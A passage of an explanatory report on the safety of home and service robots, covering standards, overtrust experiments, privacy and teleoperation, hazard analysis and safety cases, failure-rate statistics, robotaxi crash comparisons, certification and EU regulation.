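The first step matters most at home, because a toddler can't read a warning and a visitor won't see the manual. The draft also bases the required reliability of a safety function on the severity and probability of the harm and the chance of avoiding it. Someone who can't step out of the way has less chance of avoiding harm, so a robot meant for frail people should need more reliable safety functions.

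ISO's contents list has headings for mental stress, protection against unauthorised use and people's awareness of the robot. The last seems to fit the case in Macau where a humanoid startled a woman.

It is unclear whether the new edition is out. A catalogue gave the European version a publication date of 22 March 2026 but still listed it as unpublished in April. In June, ISO still listed the new edition as a final draft in the approval phase. In August, the testing company Intertek advertised a webinar, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, about an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026", which suggests that the new edition was close to publication or already out.

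### When the person and the robot react to each other

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, thinks the revision leaves out the hardest part. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that the person and the robot keep changing each other's behaviour, so safety isn't a fixed property of the machine. If the woman leans forward to take her tea, the robot may change course to avoid her, and she may then reach further to follow the cup. Both reactions are sensible, but the tea may still spill on her.

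According to Lee, the standard recognises hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that come from the relationship between person and robot. Lee also asks whose way of walking counts as normal, and criticises the working groups for not systematically including older adults, who are often the main intended users.

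The point about enforcement seems a little unfair to ISO, which can't enforce anything. Carole Franklin of A3 told ZDNet Korea, speaking about standards in general, that they aren't law but that companies have to follow them once customers or regulators demand certification. The draft also has headings for verifying autonomous decisions and people's awareness of robots. But Lee is right that a maker needs to know what result would be good enough, and a heading doesn't specify that.

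Such tests are at least possible. Pagliarani and colleagues propose measuring *legibility*, which is how quickly a robot's movement reveals its goal. Researchers could show people the start of a movement and ask what the robot is about to do. The score is the average probability people give to the true goal, with earlier moments counting for more.

Suppose the tea robot is about to hand over the cup, and researchers check at four moments, weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, the score is (2 + 1.5 + 1.4 + 1) / 10 = 0.59. A clearer movement, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1, scores 0.89 and gives the woman more time to keep her hands out of the way or get ready to take the cup.

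Pagliarani and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of what people expect depend on whom researchers sample. A movement that students find obvious may confuse someone with poor eyesight. Anyone writing a standard with a minimum score would therefore still have to answer Lee's question about who counts as normal.

### Trusting a robot too much

A person can get hurt by believing a robot that is wrong. Paul Robinette and colleagues tested this at Georgia Tech in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot labelled as an emergency guide led each volunteer to a meeting room, performing badly on the way for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building instead of the way the volunteers had come in.

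All 26 volunteers followed the robot, including those who had just watched it perform badly. Based on this sample, probably at least 89% of similar people would do the same. Most of the volunteers were students, though, and some may have assumed that a university wouldn't put them in real danger. The robot's label probably also gave it some authority.

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Maha Salem and colleagues reported a similar finding from an experiment in a house. Their robot asked 40 visitors to do odd things, such as throwing away somebody's unopened letters or pouring orange juice on a plant. Visitors who had seen the robot make mistakes rated it less trustworthy, but they were about as likely as the others to do what it asked.

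If people obey a robot after watching it fail, a warning in the manual probably won't stop them, so it seems better to limit what the robot may tell them to do. For example, a robot could remind the woman to take her tablets but leave the dose to the label. A robot's appearance matters too. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that an approachable shape can raise people's expectations before they have seen what the robot can do. NEO's makers have given it a soft knitted suit.

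### Growing attached

People also become fond of robots, and some companies now design robots to encourage this. In a June 2026 article carried by Mint, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, describes the Familiar, a furry, dog-sized robot from one of the creators of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. It is meant to form close bonds with members of the household while logging information about them. Calo objects that "someone else designed and controls it", as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026).

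In December 2024, Embodied, the maker of a companion robot for children called Moxie, announced that it was closing. The robots, which cost about $800, would stop working because they depended on the company's servers. Parents posted videos of their children in tears. Embodied later released software that let owners keep their robots running without the company. Buyers can protect against this kind of loss by choosing a robot that works without the maker's servers.

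But attachment can also do some good. A 2025 review of 41 studies of care robots for older people found benefits for depression and quality of life, along with concerns about usability and safety, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. It would be hard to keep those benefits while preventing all attachment. A more modest aim is to make sure the robot isn't a lonely person's only company and that its maker can't use the owner's affection to sell things.

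### Cameras and remote operators

A home robot needs cameras to avoid people, so it can't easily keep them physically safe without watching them. A lawyer writing for Mondaq in July 2026 lists what a humanoid could record, including video of every room, a map of the house, daily routines, people's faces and the way they walk. Guests and children haven't agreed to this, even if the owner has.

The people who handle the recordings can be a bigger problem than hackers. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that contract workers who were supposed to label pictures from test versions of a Roomba for training AI had shared some on social media, including one of a woman on the toilet. Processing images inside the robot and deleting them afterwards would prevent most such leaks, but many companies want the images for training.

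In *teleoperation*, a person controls the robot from a distance and sees through its cameras while the household is at home. NEO's version is called Expert Mode. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* explains that the owner schedules a session and admits a 1X employee by voice or phone. The employee wears a virtual-reality headset and moves the robot's body. Lights on the robot's head change colour to show that a person is in control. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, and owners can mark rooms that the robot may not enter.

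These protections are useful, but each has a drawback. Blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table, and a robot that can't enter the bathroom can't clean it. A visitor may not know what the coloured light means. Owners can opt out of having their data used by 1X for training, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*.

Remote control also brings physical risks. A human operator is probably better than today's software at recognising that the woman has fallen asleep. But if the connection adds 0.2 seconds to a human reaction time of 0.25 seconds, a robot walking at 1.4 m/s covers 63 cm before it begins to brake. The connection can also fail. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* mentions a Tesla humanoid that collapsed on camera, apparently because its operator had disconnected. The robot therefore needs to avoid people and stay upright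 by itself, even while an operator is steering it.

### Break-ins with arms

A hacker who takes over a robot can move things as well as steal photographs, as they could from a laptop. Calo's colleagues showed in 2009 that attackers could take over household robots through the internet. In 2024, hackers got into several Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in American homes, shouted racist abuse through the speakers and used one robot to chase a dog. A year later, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of several Unitree robots, including the G1. The flaw gave an attacker full control, and an infected robot could infect others nearby.

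A robot vacuum cleaner can't do much harm, but 1X says NEO can lift 154 pounds (70 kg) and move its hands at 8 m/s. Owners can also steer it from anywhere in the world with a phone and a headset, so somebody who stole an owner's login might be able to as well. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told The Jerusalem Post that some risk of a security breach always remains, despite several layers of protection.

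Passwords, encryption and prompt updates make a robot less likely to be hacked. To make a hacked robot less dangerous, designers have to put the limits on its speed and force where an intruder can't change them. If the limits are just settings in the main computer, anyone who controls that computer can change them. A separate safety controller that accepts no changes over the network is safer, and a motor too weak to hurt anyone is safer still, because hacking can't make it stronger.

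### Who may switch it off

For the same reason, a robot needs a physical off switch. A stop button in a phone app may fail when the network does, and an intruder may be able to disable it. A switch that disconnects the motors works whatever the software is doing. It may also make a two-legged robot fall, so such a robot is probably better with a stop button that brings it to rest in a safe position, plus a separate switch that cuts the power once it is there or if the stop fails.

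Everyone in the house should be able to stop the robot, including a visitor, a child and someone lying on the floor. Someone the robot has pinned against a wall can't reach a button on its back, and someone who can't speak can't use a voice command. But restarting the robot can require a code or a key, because the person who restarts it should first check that nobody is in its way.

Letting everyone stop the robot causes problems. A child may press the button for fun while the robot is helping somebody out of a chair, so the robot must keep supporting the person when it stops. A man with dementia may keep switching off the robot that reminds him to drink. His wife could reasonably have the robot alert her when he does this, but disabling the button would leave him unable to stop a machine that was hurting him. If he can still make his own decisions, he may simply not want the reminders.

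### The first households

Brenda and Brian Marquis, both 59, live in Durham, New Hampshire, with a robot they call Robbie. Brian has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash, Brenda uses a motorised wheelchair, and they couldn't find enough paid help. Robbie is a Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with a telescoping gripper that costs nearly $30,000. *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, describes how a University of New Hampshire laboratory is testing it in their home with money from the National Institute on Aging.

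Several times a day, Robbie rolls into the living room to ask Brian whether he wants to exercise, or to remind him to eat, drink or take his medicine. Sensors in the home help it identify who is in the room, and it gives prompts about washing only after Brian has gone into the bathroom. The story describes a programmed routine and doesn't mention a remote driver. Brenda says the robot saves her hours of work a day, and that she can now go out for groceries or a game of mahjong.

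This is one couple's account, with no comparison group, but the benefit sounds large and most of it involves no force. A light robot on wheels that mostly talks has few ways to injure Brian. The greater risk may come from relying on it. Brenda says that when she goes out, "Robbie's gonna take care of him", but the robot's gripper is made for water bottles and can't lift him off the floor if he falls.

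NEO can do more with its hands, but how much it can do by itself is uncertain. 1X says it works autonomously by default. Børnich told The Jerusalem Post that human operators would do most of the work at first. Mondaq's lawyer puts the robot's share at 60 to 70% without giving a source. NEO completed no task on its own when the Wall Street Journal tested it in October 2025. Even with a person in control, it took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. The Journal's account is the only one of these based on an outsider's test, but it is over a year old.

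According to 1X (2026), orders for NEO filled the first year's production capacity of more than 10,000 robots within five days. In April the factory was sending robots to the company's own laboratory and home tests, and in October the company was still taking pre-orders, so there is little experience from ordinary homes. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that Børnich has said NEO won't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. This restriction is sensible, but it means NEO couldn't bring the woman her tea.

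1X has tried to make contact with NEO gentle by padding its body and covering its joints. It also lists a head injury criterion (HIC) below 250. For a steady deceleration of a, measured in multiples of gravity, over t seconds, HIC is t × a^2.5, so a score of 250 corresponds to about 49 times gravity for 15 milliseconds. American car crash tests allow 700 for an adult dummy, so 250 is fairly reassuring, but 1X doesn't specify which collision the figure applies to. HIC also covers only head injuries. If NEO fell on an old person, it would release roughly 250 joules and might break their hip.

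Figure, another American company, began testing its Figure 03 humanoid in homes in late 2025. The robot has foam padding and fingertips that can feel a weight of three grams. In September 2026, Figure reported that its robots had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never seen, doing jobs such as folding towels and making beds. Without training on a large set of human behaviour, they completed only 9%. This is rapid progress, but the completion rate doesn't show how many of the other trials failed harmlessly, such as by leaving a towel unfolded, and how many failed in ways that could hurt someone, such as the robot falling onto the bed. The company has not published a comparable rate for how often remote operators step in during its home tests.

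A healthy couple who want their towels folded gain little from a robot, and they can get nearly all of that benefit by running it while they are out. A frail person living alone has much more to gain but can't get out of the robot's way, so it makes sense to start with the help that needs the least force. Reminders need no force, holding out a bottle needs very little, and lifting someone out of a bath needs a great deal. For Brian Marquis, an alarm that phones Brenda if he falls would probably be a better next step than a stronger robot.

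## How a robot's safety is shown

A robot that serves tea can have a padded arm, a speed limit and an off switch and still scald someone because its designers didn't consider how hot the tea would be. Anyone who claims the robot is safe has to show that its protections cover the dangers that matter and work well enough in the homes where people will use it. That work starts on paper, usually long before the robot serves anyone.

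### Spilling the tea on paper

*Hazard analysis* is a methodical search for the ways in which a system could hurt someone. For the moment when the tea robot hands over the cup, it might go like this:

1. List what could go wrong. Hot tea could land in the woman's lap.
2. Trace the causes. The robot might let go too early, the dog might bump its arm, or the cup might be too full.
3. Rate the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot serves four cups a day and spills one in 500, that a fifth of the spills land on her, and that half of those cause a burn that needs treatment. She would then get a burn about once every three and a half years.
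4. Choose a measure. The maker could serve the tea cooler, in a cup with a lid.
5. Rate the risk again. If the lid holds in nine spills out of ten, and the cooler tea burns her in only one case out of 50, she would get a burn about once in 850 years.

For a new robot, most of these figures would be guesses. Many engineers therefore rate risks in words such as "high" and "medium", which avoids false precision but makes it harder to tell whether a safety measure has reduced a risk enough. Even one burn per household every 850 years means about 12 burns a year if 10,000 households own the robot.

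A measure can also create new hazards. If the woman has stiff fingers, she may spill the tea while prising off the lid, so the engineers have to add that hazard to the list and repeat the steps.

### Guide words and control loops

A hazard that nobody lists gets no rating and no measure. Engineers in the 1960s developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to make such gaps less likely. A team goes through a design piece by piece and applies standard guide words, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", to whatever each piece should do. A later version for computer systems, called SHARD, uses five words. Applied to the handover of the cup, they give:

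| Guide word | What could happen | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The robot never lets go, and she tugs until the tea spills | A faulty grip sensor |
| Commission | The robot holds out tea that nobody ordered, over a sleeping woman | It took a voice on television for an order |
| Early | It lets go before she has hold of the cup | Her sleeve caught on the handle |
| Late | It still grips the cup as she lifts it | Slow software |
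| Value | The tea is far too hot | A faulty thermometer |

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a different method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst draws the people and machines as controllers that act on one another and receive feedback. For each action, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to take it, leave it out, take it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long.

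Suppose the robot's software treats a tug on the cup as a sign that the woman has hold of it. She sees the arm stop moving, reaches out and touches the handle. The robot lets go, and the cup falls. Every part worked as designed, and the woman acted sensibly. An analyst using guide words might also have found this accident, under "early". But STPA requires the analyst to write down what information the software and the woman each have at that moment, which makes the misunderstanding easier to find.

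In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) used both methods on MammoBot, a prototype for women who can't hold the positions a breast X-ray requires. Staff can't hold a patient up during the exposure because of the radiation, so two robot arms support her instead. The robot therefore can't keep its distance from her. Training wouldn't help her much either, because she would meet the robot only once every three years.

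The researchers worked with radiographers, lawyers and a spinal injuries charity, among others, and divided a session into eight stages, from start-up to releasing the patient. They applied the guide words throughout, then used STPA to look for mistakes by the radiographer or the patient. Many of the hazards came from bad timing and misunderstandings rather than equipment failure. For example, a radiographer might approve a posture before the patient has settled, or the patient might move before the arms have returned to rest.

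The revision tightened all 19 of MammoBot's original requirements and added eight. MammoBot originally had to obey the radiographer within one second. Under the revised rule, it first has to confirm that the patient is ready and her posture is valid, and the one-second limit starts after that. The X-ray stays locked until her posture is stable, the arms are still, she has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed.

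One of the new rules requires more than one confirmation before the robot releases the patient. This should prevent a fall if somebody presses a button too soon, but it could also delay the release of a patient who is in pain. Another rule makes the robot's arms go slack when the system detects discomfort, but this won't help if the system misses it.

Stefanakos and colleagues analysed a planned procedure, with no real patients. They present the requirements as a starting point for testing, not as a guarantee. Their study also can't show which method finds more hazards, because they used STPA only for human mistakes.

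### Claim, argument and evidence

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain began to require one for every offshore oil and gas installation after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A very short one for the tea robot might read:

- **Claim:** The woman can take tea from the robot with an acceptably low risk of a serious scald.
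- **Argument:** A serious scald requires a spill of hot tea. The robot hardly ever drops the cup, and it doesn't serve tea hot enough to burn her quickly.
- **Evidence about the grip:** The robot handed over 3,000 cups to 20 volunteers and dropped none.
- **Evidence about the heat:** A thermometer in the tray stops the robot from serving tea above 50°C, and the thermometer passed its tests.

The evidence about the grip is true, but it supports the claim only if the woman's hands are like the volunteers', which is an unwritten assumption. If the volunteers were the company's own engineers, they had strong hands. The woman has arthritis and can't hold the cup's weight, though she can pull on it hard enough to make the robot let go. The maker could repeat the trial with people who have a weak grip. It could also have the robot put the cup on a table beside her, so that the argument wouldn't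 depend on her grip at the moment of handover.

Learned components make such arguments harder, because nobody can read a neural network's rules. Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for making the arguments. AMLAS (2021) deals with a single learned component in six stages: define its role in the system, set its safety requirements, gather the data, train the model, test it, and put it into use. Each stage produces part of the safety case. Suppose the tea robot has a model that judges whether the woman is awake. The model might be required to work by lamplight and when she wears glasses. The developers would then have to show that the training data include pictures taken in those conditions, and that the model meets the requirement on pictures not used in training.

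York's other method, SACE (2022), covers the whole autonomous system. It starts with the setting where the robot is meant to work, and one of its eight stages deals with what happens when the robot is outside that setting, such as when a power cut leaves the room dark. Both methods set out what engineers have to argue and which evidence to collect, but neither sets the level of safety a robot must reach. AMLAS mainly suits models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. It is much harder to apply to a large general-purpose model whose training data are too vast for anyone to inspect.

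### When the author wants the answer to be yes

The people who write a safety case usually want to sell or use the machine, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. They had left over 40% of the hazards they identified "open". Leveson has made a similar criticism of safety cases in general, and thinks engineers should look for ways a system is unsafe instead of arguing that it is safe.

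Independent review is the usual answer, but it is probably worth little unless the reviewers have time to read the evidence, the skill to criticise it and the authority to reject the case. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that this company had signed off the work without properly checking it. It also helps if the people making the case have to list the best reasons for thinking their claim false, and answer each one.

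Reviewers need access to unfavorable results as well. Yang and colleagues cite a lawsuit by Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at Figure, who alleged that the company's humanoids could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Figure rejects his account, and an outsider can't tell who is right without seeing the measurements.

### Three million quiet hours

A maker can also run the robot for a long time and count its dangerous failures. If these happen at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of getting through n hours without one is e^(−rn). When a robot has run for n hours with no dangerous failures, statisticians take the value of r that makes this chance 5% as the upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence, because a failure-free run would be even less likely at any higher rate. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three.

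Performance Level d allows a safety function at most one dangerous failure per million hours. To show by testing alone that a function meets this limit, robots must run for a total of 3 million hours without such a failure. Running day and night, one robot would take 342 years to do this, and 1,000 robots would take 125 days. If one failure occurs during the test, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

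The 3,000 cups in the safety case are weaker evidence than they seem, because by this rule they are compatible with one drop in every 1,000 cups, or more than one a year at four cups a day. If Agility's 65,000 hours of robot work included no dangerous failures, they would show only that the rate of such failures is below one in about 22,000 hours, and those robots worked behind barriers.

A high success rate is comparatively easy to show. A robot needs only 300 faultless movements in a row to demonstrate 99% reliability, which takes about 43 minutes at 10,000 movements a day. At that pace, 99% reliability still allows the 100 errors a day that Rachman and colleagues calculated.

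The test hours also have to involve the risk being assessed. Hours spent folding laundry in an empty flat provide hardly any evidence that a robot can safely hand someone tea. If each robot spends ten minutes a day within reach of a person, and only those minutes count, the thousand robots need 49 years instead of 125 days to collect the same number of hours. In 1993, the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing alone can't show that software has an extremely low failure rate. Engineers therefore need other evidence as well, such as a complete analysis of a safety controller simple enough to allow one.

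Software updates make the problem worse because the count of operating hours starts again with each new version. If 1,000 robots run continuously and get new software every 30 days, each version collects 720,000 hours, enough to show a rate below one in 240,000 hours.

Testing doesn't always have to start from zero after an update. If the update changes only the robot's voice and leaves a separate safety controller alone, the hours the robot has already run are still good evidence about that controller. It is harder to say what has changed in a learned model, because training it to fold towels may also alter how the robot holds a cup. Makers can repeat a fixed set of tests after each update and try it in a few homes first. These checks catch bad mistakes but miss rare ones, because even 100 robots running for a week without a failure can rule out only failures more frequent than about one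 in 5,600 hours.

### Counting crashes

Driverless taxis are the only kind of robot that has spent enough time among the public for researchers to count serious accidents, and even that took years. In their 2016 paper "Driving to Safety", Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more often than American drivers do. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened its service to the public in 2020 and had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

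The most recent independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Crash reports were hard to compare in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) because robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact to the government, even a scrape, but human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

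The three researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024. They excluded about a quarter, including those on private property and those in which a person had been driving. They judged that a reasonable person in an ordinary car might have reported 159 of the remaining 736 to the police. Sixty-four of those 159 involved a Waymo with no driver, and the researchers compared these 64 with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, leaving out freeways, where driverless Waymos didn't yet go.

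| | Waymo without a driver | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | About 50 million | About 222 billion |
| Crashes | 64 | 900,509 |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The rate hardly differed in Austin, though Waymo had just two crashes there.

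Some of the gap may come from the comparison itself. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and the researchers lacked the mileage figures to adjust for this. About half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

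Waymo's own comparison shows 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The first figure is almost the same as the 81% that Teoh and colleagues found, but the two analyses assume very different crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo assumes 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS assumes 1.27. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from Waymo's adjustment for driving mainly in the busiest parts of the city. That adjustment is sensible, but it has a large effect on the result for a single city.

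Waymo's estimate for serious crashes is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because that count is so small, the true average could be nearly nine, which would still be 85% below the human figure. Insurance claims show a similar reduction. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of new cars with modern safety aids.

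People still dispute whether autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) treats the question as open, while The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* considers it settled. The Argument quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who can't think of any obvious crash data that Waymo should release but hasn't, though he would like outsiders to do more of the analysis. A group called Impact NYC reported that Waymos have serious crashes more often than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, calls this simply wrong. If Waymo's count is right, Impact NYC's claim would require those cars to average fewer than one serious crash per 90 million miles, which is hard to believe.

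The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers where they now operate is therefore strong, but it is of little use in judging other companies' cars. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate crash rates, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which covers every company that files reports, can compare the types of crash but not how often they happen. In 2023, a taxi run by Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Bloomberg reports that California regulators concluded Cruise had been less than truthful about the incident. General Motors later closed the company.

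### From the road to the living room

None of this shows that a home robot is safe, even one that runs on similar software. A taxi is designed never to touch anyone, while the tea robot has to reach towards a person several times a day. The tea robot also has to move around dogs and rugs, without the lanes, signs and widely known rules that roads have.

There is also no human injury rate to compare a home robot's with. Police record millions of crashes, and governments estimate how far people drive, so researchers can calculate a human crash rate. Nobody records how often a daughter spills tea on her mother, or how many cups she carries. Even for cars, Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) says there is no common yardstick for companies' safety claims. A useful yardstick for home robots would need at least the hours spent within reach of people, the number of handovers or lifts,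 and every injury, including those that happen while someone steers the robot remotely.

Collecting such figures exposes people to a robot before anyone knows how safe it is. Schneier on Security quotes an argument that compares this with drug testing, where a company can't excuse deaths in a trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. Medicine handles this risk by starting with small, supervised trials and stopping them if they go badly. A robot maker could do the same, starting in homes where somebody else is present.

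### What a certificate covers

Companies such as TÜV SÜD, UL Solutions and Intertek test and certify robots, and the manufacturer usually pays them. National accreditation bodies check that these companies are competent. An assessor typically reads the design documents or source code, then tests the machine. The certificate applies to a particular model, standard and use, and sometimes to just one part, such as the safety controller. It doesn't show that the robot will be safe after an update or in a job the assessor didn't consider.

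*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts from TÜV SÜD and the German accident insurers' safety institute helped to assess three robots over three years: a talking robot for a library, a litter collector for parks and a sweeper for a station underpass. The sweeper stopped, as it should, for a test cylinder, when its emergency button was pressed and at the edge of a staircase.

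The litter collector was harder to judge, because existing test objects imitate adults and not children. The experts made their own, including a cylinder 50 centimetres tall to represent a squatting five-year-old and a thin chrome pipe for the leg of a charcoal grill. The robot's camera detected most of the objects but missed the grill leg at least once. This didn't officially matter, because only the bumper counted as a safety device, but a robot can burn people without touching them if it knocks over a lit grill.

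They also drove the robot into devices that measure impact force. The robot normally moved at 0.3 m/s, but under remote control it went faster, and the impact force exceeded the acceptable limit. An assessor who had tested only the automatic mode would have missed this, and the same could happen with a home robot that an employee sometimes steers remotely.

The panel skipped safety tests in the final round, which was held in real public places, partly because the robots hadn't changed. But Memmesheimer and colleagues also say the robots were continuously developed, and admit that nobody systematically recorded the software versions. Readers therefore can't confirm that the robots in the park and the underpass were the same as those that had passed the earlier tests.

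### Simulations and demonstrations

A child might run in front of a particular robot only once in a thousand hours. A simulation can produce a thousand such scenes in an afternoon, with different floors, lighting and speeds, without anyone getting hurt. These scenes count as evidence only if the simulated robot behaves like the real one, so engineers repeat some of them with the real machine and a dummy and compare the results. Benchmarks, such as Google's questions about dangerous household situations, also take little effort to run. They are good for finding weaknesses and comparing models, but a score on questions about pictures doesn't show how often a robot will fail.

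A robot can also pass each test separately and still be unsafe. Yang and colleagues stress that an error in one component can spread to those that depend on it. If the camera software classifies a sleeping woman as awake, the planner may correctly order a handover and the gripper correctly let go, but the tea will still spill in her lap. They want developers to test hardware, software and people's interactions with the robot together, in simulation and in the real world.

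Public demonstrations are weaker evidence than either. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, points out that a polished demo shows only what a robot can do under ideal conditions. He cites Erikk Cass of iMerit, who estimates that humanoids' systems for collecting failures and learning from them are about a decade behind those of driverless cars. iMerit sells data services to companies that build such systems, which may bias the estimate slightly, but no humanoid maker has published mileage and crash figures comparable to Waymo's.

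Academic research has similar gaps. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most were about physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards, or social and ethical questions, and standards lagged behind the technology. The number of papers on a subject doesn't measure how well it is understood, but the imbalance matters to certifiers, who can already measure how hard a robot's arm hits a dummy but have no agreed pass mark for how reliably a robot must notice that someone has fallen asleep in an armchair.

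## Laws, regulators and liability

Nearly everyone agrees that people need protection from robots, and laws can oblige manufacturers and employers to provide it. A law can make a manufacturer show that a robot meets certain requirements before selling it, and can make the manufacturer or an employer deal with dangers while the robot is in use. It can also make somebody pay after an injury, and require companies to report injuries so that designers and lawmakers learn from them.

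Laws usually leave the technical detail to standards, which are voluntary in principle, but a company that ignores them can get into legal difficulty. In the European Union, if a maker follows a standard that the EU has officially listed for a law, the authorities presume that the robot meets the requirements the standard covers. A maker that doesn't follow the standard has to show that the robot meets them some other way, which is usually slower and more expensive. In the United States, an inspector or an injured person's lawyer can use a published standard as evidence that a company should have known about a danger and how to reduce it.

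### A home robot under the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It may not cover every home robot, because it excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. It doesn't define "household appliance", which makes it hard to classify a robot that serves tea and helps someone out of a chair.

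If the tea robot does count as machinery, its maker has to do the following:

1. Assess the risks, including foreseeable misuse and any hazards that could arise as the robot learns.
2. Reduce those risks in the order that ISO's draft for service robots also uses, starting with the design and leaving warnings until last.
3. Compile a technical file and carry out the required assessment, with an outside body if necessary.
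4. Sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark, and give the household essential safety information on paper.
5. Keep the file for at least ten years, fix or recall robots that don't comply, and tell the authorities immediately if those robots are dangerous.

The regulation covers several problems that standards for home robots have barely addressed. A robot must withstand foreseeable attacks by hackers, and losing its wireless connection must not create a hazard. A robot that learns must stay within its defined task and space, and where relevant it must tell its operators what it is about to do in a way they can understand. Makers must also consider the stress that being around the robot can cause. These duties are binding, but the regulation sets no threshold for meeting any of them.

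The regulation requires that a power failure not lead to a hazardous situation and that the machine be stable enough not to fall. Read literally, this would rule out a two-legged robot that collapses when its battery fails. But where current technology can't meet an objective, the regulation requires the maker to come as close as possible. An inspector could reasonably ask why a home robot needs legs if a wheeled base would fully meet the objective. ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026), a Serbian catalogue entry, links the planned ISO standard for balancing robots to the regulation, but the standard excludes household robots, so it won't resolve this question.

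Makers assess most machines themselves. They need a *notified body*, an independent organisation authorised by a national government, if a safety function depends on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". When such a system is built into a robot, the notified body assesses only that system. A learned camera system that stops a robot's arm when a child is near would probably need this outside assessment, but a model that decides how hot to make the tea might not, even though it could scald someone.

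The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" either. If the term covers only systems that learn after sale, a maker can avoid the outside assessment by freezing the model before shipping it. Intertek's *Self evolving behaviour in machinery* argues that a frozen model may still qualify if training has taught it to respond flexibly to new situations. Intertek sells assessments and would gain from this reading, but there is a good reason for it: nobody can predict everything a frozen network will do either. The European Commission is preparing a guide, which won't be legally binding. In October 2026 its editors had not fully approved the drafts on AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

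### The AI Act as amended

The EU's AI Act sets requirements such as risk management, suitable training data and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

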